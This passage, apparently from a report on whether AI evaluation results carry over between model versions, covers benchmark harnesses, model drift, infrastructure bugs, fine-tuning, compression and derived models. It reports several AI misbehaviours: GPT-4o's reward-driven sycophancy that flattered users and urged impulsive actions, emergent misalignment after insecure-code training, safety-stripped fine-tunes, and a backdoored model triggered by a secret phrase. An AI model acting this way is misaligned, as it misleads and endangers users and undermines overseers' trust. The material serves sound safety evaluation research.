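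GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, but it did so with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both figures, and ARC Prize lists the 100% in its results table.

The scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls "harnesses", differ mostly in memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's September post on the previous model, describes them. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

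A dispute in July 2026 led to the second harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own API, one to keep the reasoning and one to condense old text, and got 38.3%, above the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official setup. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that scaffolds built for the benchmark were not allowed, but general settings open to all API users were fair if the settings and the cost were clearly reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* read this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

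For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usual comparison for this model, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, and those scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores on one scaffold and barely affects them on the other, so the benefit of more reasoning depends on the scaffold. Similarly, the effect of each of the five differences between the two o3 versions may depend on the others.

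ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither gives the model's true score, but the Provider Adapter score matters more to a customer who uses those features. Only the Standard score is still useful for tracking progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. It rose by 7.6 points, while the Provider Adapter score had almost no room left to rise.

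The choice of scaffold also changes which model ranks first. On the standard scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, by Faisal's figures. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, which presumably also comes from an adapted scaffold. ARC Prize promised in September to label both conditions on its leaderboard, but this table has neither label. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent jump of 92 points in two months. On the standard scaffold, the rise was about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

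## GPT-4 and GPT-4o as models changed while in use

The tested versions of o1 and o3 already differed from the products on release day. A product can also come to differ from the tested version later, because developers keep training a model after its release and often release the new version under the old name.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered all four snapshots through its API. The study first covered four tasks, and a revision that autumn covered eight.

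The most widely shared result came from asking the models 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" and telling them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The table gives GPT-4's results on this and other tests.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers, correct | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Counting "happy" numbers step by step, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
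| 50 easy coding problems, code accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| 100 sensitive questions, answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same 100 questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| 1,506 opinion-poll questions, gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches, correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, which OpenAI denied. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

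Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They noted that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. They then gave the same four versions 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite", without doing the arithmetic. In one answer, the March version listed the possible factors of 19997 and asserted, without testing them, that none divided it.

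The coding result had a similar problem. In June, GPT-4 had started wrapping its code in the marks that make a chat window display it as a code block, and the grading site rejected anything that wasn't pure code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was right. Chen and colleagues checked this in the revised study. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%, so the June version was better at solving the problems even though far fewer of its answers ran as submitted.

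Chen and colleagues also added composite numbers to the prime test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on equal numbers of primes and composites, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. The March figure is well above 50%, so they probably went too far in calling all four versions "equally awful". Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are easy to spot, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

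The happy-number test is better evidence, because a lucky yes-or-no guess can't produce a good score. (A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits.) When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step work, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Asking for it raised the March score by 56.6 points but the June score by only 3.2, because the June version mostly ignored the request. This is a change in behaviour, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but it removed nearly all the benefit of a very common prompt.

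Their general explanation was that chatbots acquire capabilities in pretraining, which developers don't repeat, while later fine-tuning brings out or suppresses those capabilities. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but it fits newer models less well because long reinforcement learning after pretraining can add a lot of skill, as the K2-Horizon checkpoints showed.

So the study undermines claims about how GPT-4 responds to a fixed prompt, including some safety claims, but it doesn't refute a claim that GPT-4 can do something under some prompt. The June GPT-4 resisted a popular jailbreak much better than the March version, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% of the jailbroken questions in March and 96% in June. A claim in 2023 that "ChatGPT" had become harder to jailbreak would have been right only about GPT-4.

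The study also shows that customers' software can break, or start working, without any change on their side. The March GPT-4 scored 1.2% on the Wikipedia questions partly because the software required answers in a set format. In one case the model found the right answer, but the software couldn't read it and reported an error.

Average scores can hide much of the change between versions. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of that is randomness. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% of the opinion questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of its answers to those questions changed between the two versions.

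### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The 2023 comparison was possible because OpenAI kept both versions available. ChatGPT users, unlike API users, usually can't choose between versions. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by May 2025. The April 2025 update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

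OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published just after the withdrawal, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) has most of the detail. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The cause lay in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses in post-training, where several reward signals score the model's responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting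 sycophancy. If we treat the total reward as a weighted sum, adding a term reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same.

OpenAI then put the model through its usual review:

- **Offline tests** of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness generally looked good.
- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users got the new version, suggested that they liked it.
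- **Expert testers**, who chat with each new model before launch, were less happy. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** focused mostly on harm by malicious users. They also covered the model's answers on topics such as suicide and health.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it counted thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them.

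OpenAI decided the positive numbers outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Users had little warning. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive".

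Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce every update and explain its known limitations.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring detected more flagged content. The notes for a voice update that month list known limitations. But the March 16, 2026 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant is a single sentence about better tone and fewer teaser-style phrases, with no limitations or test results.

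### What the GPT-4o system card still covered

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8. More than 100 outside testers had worked on various versions of the model between early March and late June. The card gives October 2023 as the training data cutoff, but OpenAI moved the cutoff to June 2024 in a January 2025 update, which left even the card's basic description out of date.

The card's positive capability claims probably still held, since OpenAI presented its later updates to GPT-4o as improvements. For example, GPT-4o scored 89% on one set of medical exam questions. That score could have fallen slightly, as GPT-4's medical score did in 2023, but a large drop would be surprising.

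The card's findings that GPT-4o lacked a capability had aged worse. In 2024 GPT-4o solved none of the college-level hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and completed none of 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. OpenAI had since advertised updates that made the model better at maths, science and coding, so it might no longer score zero. The Low ratings for hacking and autonomy were probably still correct, but the best evidence for that came from outside the card. OpenAI had also rated a near-final checkpoint of o1, a stronger model, Low in both areas.

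OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as marginally Medium for persuasion because its articles and chatbots shifted political opinions more than human-written material in three of twelve comparisons. A change in the model's personality is directly relevant to this rating, since a flattering model might be more persuasive, or it might agree with people and leave their opinions unchanged.

Refusal rates also needed to be measured again. In the card, 95% of GPT-4o's text responses to a set of safety tests were not unsafe, but that figure applies to the 2024 model. OpenAI ran safety checks on the April update, but it describes such testing in system cards for "big new launches", and it had expected this update to be subtle. Safeguards outside the model's parameters are easier to carry over to a new version. For example, a separate classifier ends a voice conversation if GPT-4o starts speaking in an unapproved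 voice, and retraining the model for text chat wouldn't change that classifier.

The card contained no sycophancy result that could go out of date. The closest it came was a discussion of emotional reliance. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and OpenAI said it would study the matter further. The rollback didn't make the card current again either, because it restored the version from just before the April update, which was also newer than the one in the card.

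### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

In the GPT-4 and GPT-4o cases, OpenAI had changed the parameters *w*. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes several weeks in which three faults in the software that runs Claude made its answers worse, although nobody had retrained the model.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

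The second fault came from a misconfiguration on August 25 that affected Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third bug was harder to find. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks at random from the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had put in a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a different bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens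 return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic's own evaluations didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests must also have made the problem harder to detect. If misrouted answers scored 20 points worse on some test (an invented figure), misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by only 0.16 points, far too little to notice in an ordinary benchmark run. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

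Around this time, Anthropic told developers in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date are "identical across all platforms and do not change", and that developers could rely on stable performance. The first claim was true of the parameters, but the same snapshot performed differently depending on where a customer bought it, because misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's current warning about "minor differences" under a fixed ID covers the router and sampling logic that failed in 2025, although the difference wasn't minor for the users affected then.

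### Fixed versions, changelogs and retirement notices

A developer can avoid most changes in *w* by pinning, which means using an identifier that always refers to the same version. The main providers all offer such identifiers, or close equivalents, on different terms.

| Provider | Fixed name | Name that moves | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
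| Anthropic | Every model ID since Claude 4.6 | Short aliases for some older models | At least 60 days |
| Google | Stable versions, such as gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-flash-latest | Retirement dates listed by model; none announced for gemini-3.5-flash |

The OpenAI periods come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which allows faster retirement for safety or legal reasons, and the Anthropic period comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google lists release and retirement dates for its stable versions. Its aliases can move quickly. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed gemini-flash-latest to it the same day, according to an archived changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

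Anthropic makes the most explicit promise about what stays fixed, committing not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID. Here "configuration" excludes the software around the model, which *c* includes in the (*w*, *c*) notation. Customers also have less control over *c* on Claude 4.7 and later models, where they can no longer change temperature or two related settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Anthropic removed these settings from its newest API version in October 2026. Researchers can't follow a published method on those models if it sets the temperature to zero.

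Some OpenAI product names can refer to different models over time, even where the exact version matters a lot for safety. OpenAI's *Models* lists Daybreak Red as "an alias for advanced cybersecurity models", meant for authorised security testing. An assessment of Daybreak Red therefore needs to state the date and the underlying model.

Changelogs are supposed to supply that information, but they vary in detail. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one customer asks when the gpt-4o alias changed, and another complains that OpenAI repointed some audio models without saying so. OpenAI counts changes in behaviour between dated versions as backwards-compatible and tells developers to expect them. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it admitted that it didn't yet know how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

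A developer also can't log a change it doesn't know about. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and accidentally shortened a third, Extended. It restored Extended on February 4. Anyone who tested the model on Extended between those dates got less reasoning than the label implied and could only find out afterwards from the release notes.

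Even a model version that never changes is eventually retired. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed a year of availability from launch. The notice period is now 60 days, though Anthropic still gives current models an earliest retirement date, usually about a year after release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days' notice before Anthropic retired it on November 30, 2026. Two months may be enough to move an application to a new model, but it is short for a hospital or regulator that has to repeat a long assessment.

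Retiring a model also prevents customers from rerunning old tests to settle disputes about it. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October 23, so customers can't rerun Chen and colleagues' comparison unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity. OpenAI is also due to remove the released o3, which scored far below the December 2024 preview, from the API on December 11. Anthropic has retired all five models named in its 2025 postmortem. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies, has committed to preserving model parameters long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

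## Fine-tuned and compressed versions and the original model's safety results

In the cases so far, the developer that published the results also made the later change. Fine-tuned and compressed versions often come from someone else, such as a hospital that trains an open model on its own notes or a hobbyist who shrinks one to fit on a laptop. These versions usually keep the original model's name in their own, and users may assume that the original's safety results apply to them too.

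### Why refusals can weaken

Fine-tuning continues from where post-training, with its refusal training, left off. It adjusts the parameters to make the answers in the new data more probable. If θ is the parent's parameters and Δθ is the change, training looks for the Δθ that minimises

−Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where *u*ᵢ is a request in the new data and *a*ᵢ is the desired answer. Unless the data includes refusals, nothing in this sum rewards the model for refusing. The parameters that produce refusals are free to move if that helps with anything else.

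Researchers disagree about why safety results so often get worse after fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the parameters, so a small change can undo it. Fine-tuning may also pull the model back towards what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal.

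*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that three audio models could still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning but were less likely to refuse them. Their rate of harmful compliance rose from single digits to as high as 87%. The fine-tuning used specially selected harmless data, so ordinary harmless data would probably do less damage.

### Harmful and harmless training data

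In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose parameters Meta had published. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
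|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

The rows for harmless training data matter more for the scope of a claim. Someone who trains a model on harmful examples knows that its safeguards have probably gone, but a company that builds a school tutor from harmless exercises may not suspect this. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca helped only partly, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7%, still more than three times its original rate.

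Later studies of fine-tuning on harmless data have found less consistent effects. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school maths problems weakened safety in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that safety did not consistently rise or fall across several models and fine-tuning methods. Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama's safety held up best.

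In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, a 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Qi and colleagues, who made a single pass through their harmless data.

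Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement error that makes fine-tuning look more dangerous than it is. Models trained on multiple-choice questions started answering harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge rated many of these useless answers as unsafe. This error is less likely to affect the original Alpaca and Dolly results, because those datasets teach models to answer in full sentences.

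Repeating a fine-tuning run may not reproduce its safety result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, reports different harmfulness scores for models whose fine-tuning differed only in the random seed. A customer who retrains a model every month with the same procedure therefore needs to test every new version.

### Emergent misalignment

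Fine-tuning can change more than a model's refusals. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on a narrow coding task had changed its answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training data was 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model said that AI should enslave humans and suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was tired of her husband, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

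The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original model almost never did. The lower figure is the better estimate because Betley's team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour.

The comparison models narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several:

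- **Secure code.** A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment.
- **Insecure code on request.** When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the same answers caused no misalignment, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough.
- **Less data.** Training on 500 different examples had little effect.
- **A jailbroken GPT-4o.** This version, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so much more often than the insecure-code model. But the insecure-code model did worse on tests of deception and truthfulness and on open-ended questions.

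The last comparison matters most for claims about derived models. When the researchers asked the insecure-code model for a napalm recipe, it refused. A developer who tested only whether the fine-tuned model refused harmful requests could have concluded that the original model's safety results still held.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 new prompts. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one. The two consistent cases were among the largest models tested.

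The misalignment also appeared late. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply, so a safety result for one checkpoint of a fine-tune may not hold for the next. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early avoids the problem. This is useful advice, but a non-significant difference in 720 answers doesn't rule out a low rate of misaligned answers.

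Other training data can have a stronger effect than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 27% to 35% after fine-tuning on medical, finance and sports data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect.

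A single misalignment score can also hide differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways. The researchers also warn that a loss of capability can be mistaken for misalignment in the usual tests, the same problem that single-letter answers caused in tests of harmfulness.

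### Can tests of the parent predict its fine-tunes?

A safer original model does not necessarily produce safer fine-tuned versions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models, some of which started with much lower misalignment rates than others. All four became misaligned after training on each of three narrow datasets, and their worst answers were about equally extreme.

Tests of the parent model's outputs can't guarantee how a fine-tuned version will behave, because two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two parameters, *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. In one copy both parameters are 1. In the other, *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1. Both copies return *x* for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Suppose each is then trained for one small step of size α on an example with *x* = 1, where *g*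 is the slope of the error with respect to the output. The product *w*₂*w*₁ changes by about −α*g*(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). The sum in brackets is 2 for the first copy and 100.01 for the second, so the same training step changes the second copy's behaviour about 50 times as much.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) use a matrix version of this idea. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model can avoid every forbidden answer and then give one after a single training step on harmless data. Even unlimited questioning before that step wouldn't reveal the problem. They also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, jailbreak safety and honesty, but failed them after one such step.

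They made those models fragile on purpose, so we can't infer from the result how often ordinary training produces fragile ones. The result does mean that the parent model's safety results can't guarantee the safety of its fine-tuned versions, but a developer can still gather evidence by fine-tuning the parent in several ways and testing the resulting models.

### Compressed copies

Compression, also called quantisation, adds no training data, so a compressed copy that still answers well might seem as safe as the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this on 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, measuring the quality of their ordinary answers and how often they refused harmful requests.

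In ten copies, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality improved or fell by less than 5. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the main quality score rose by 8.

| Format | Copies tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Rejected after all safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 or 5 bits (GGUF) | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits (GGUF) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
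| 3 bits (GGUF) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 bits (GGUF) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 bits (AWQ) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 bits (GPTQ) | 6 | 4 | 5 |

GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ are common compression formats. At 5 bits and above, refusal rates scored by an AI judge changed by less than 3 points, so the original's refusal results applied fairly well to these models. At 4 bits, how well they applied depended on the format. A claim about "the 4-bit version" is therefore too vague, since one 4-bit copy may behave like the original while another no longer refuses most of what the original refused.

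Kadadekar covered only short exchanges in English and used AI judges, although a second judge confirmed all ten cases. Larger models may do better. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, with larger models behaving more consistently across compression methods and moderate compression sometimes improving resistance to jailbreaks. The K2-Horizon compression results measured capability, so they don't show whether compression affects safety.

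A quick check could show which copies need full testing. Kadadekar built one based on changes in the wording of refusals, and it flagged all ten bad copies while clearing about half of the total. But he tuned it on the same copies and says it needs recalibrating before anyone uses it elsewhere.

### When a fine-tune adds a capability

People mostly fine-tune models to improve their performance at something, and it usually works. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, accuracy on the target task rose for nearly every model and dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore also give a derivative a dangerous capability that the developer claimed the parent model lacked. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can take a model well beyond its advertised capabilities.

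Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after pretraining did. But Casper and colleagues note that a model trained this way can still answer questions about the subject when a user supplies a textbook or paper. In the notation used earlier, the user has restored the capability by changing *c* without changing *w*.

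### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw them later, so before release it needs to consider the versions others are likely to make from them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and they describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

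They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused but kept its general capabilities. They then trained further versions for biology and for hacking, and compared them with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High risk threshold in both areas.

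Biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't show how much it knew. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on the same questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same.

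Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version failed the simulated network attacks unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach High capability in either area even after this training. Testing the fine-tuned model supports that claim much better than testing the unmodified model would have, but Wallace and colleagues used small datasets and simple scaffolds, and didn't try further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A better-equipped attacker, or an average one two years later, might get further. They also worked from a near-final checkpoint and warn that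 their numbers aren't exactly comparable with the card's. The difference probably matters less than it did for o1, because their own training changed the model far more on the dangerous tasks than final adjustments would.

OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also warned that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

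Few developers had reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, as of that October, and only gpt-oss reported tests of modified versions. The practice has since spread a little: Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning its Inkling models before release, on the grounds that refusals are not a lasting safeguard once the parameters are public. The concern is realistic. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

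There is no standard method yet for testing modified versions of a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should consider the whole range of possible modifications, including fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models. Nobody can test every combination, so developers should report which modifications they tried and how much effort they put into each.

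### Which claims carry over, and who can test them

A claim that the original model can do something usually also holds for its fine-tuned and compressed versions. The exceptions are small models that have been heavily compressed and models fine-tuned so narrowly that they answer everything with a single letter. A claim that the original model can't do something probably holds for compressed versions too, provided the original test got around the model's refusals. It holds for fine-tuned versions only if the developer tested such versions, and only when the attacker doing the fine-tuning has roughly the resources the developer assumed.

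Safety claims are the least likely to hold for fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model. Mild compression may preserve refusal rates, but for any fine-tuned version, the original model's safety results are at best a reason to expect a decent starting point.

Only the original model's developer can test likely derivatives while it can still hold back the release, but it can't foresee what everyone will do with the model. Sites such as Hugging Face, which host many of the derivatives, see far more of them but would struggle to test thousands of models. According to Casper and colleagues, even working out which model came from which would, with current methods, take millions of comparisons.

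*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations that download someone else's fine-tune can test it for their own use, but often don't know how its maker trained it. This seriously limits their testing, because a fine-tune can have bad behaviour that tests miss. Qi and colleagues made one that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of their test instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of the same instructions when a secret phrase was added.

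The person who fine-tuned a model is usually in the best position to check whether the original's safety results still hold. They know the training data and the intended use, and they have both versions, so they can run the same safety tests on each, with both open-ended questions and harmful requests. When the original is a closed model fine-tuned through an API, its developer can also run these tests before customers can use the result. The European Union's rule for modified models will require few people to do any of this, because its threshold is a third of the original training compute, far more than most fine-tunes use.

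## Testing whether two versions behave alike

The most direct bridging evidence comes from running two versions on the same tests and comparing the results. This comparison requires a measure of how much the results differ, a decision about how large a difference matters, and enough test questions to detect a difference of that size.

### Comparing abilities and comparing answers

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two direct measures of how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, and a way to estimate the change that takes fewer resources. The study is meant to help regulators decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

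The first measure compares capability profiles. Each model gets a level in four cognitive domains, based on how difficult the questions are that it can handle. If *C*ₒ,ᵢ and *C*ₐ,ᵢ are the original and altered models' levels in domain *i*, the distance between the models is

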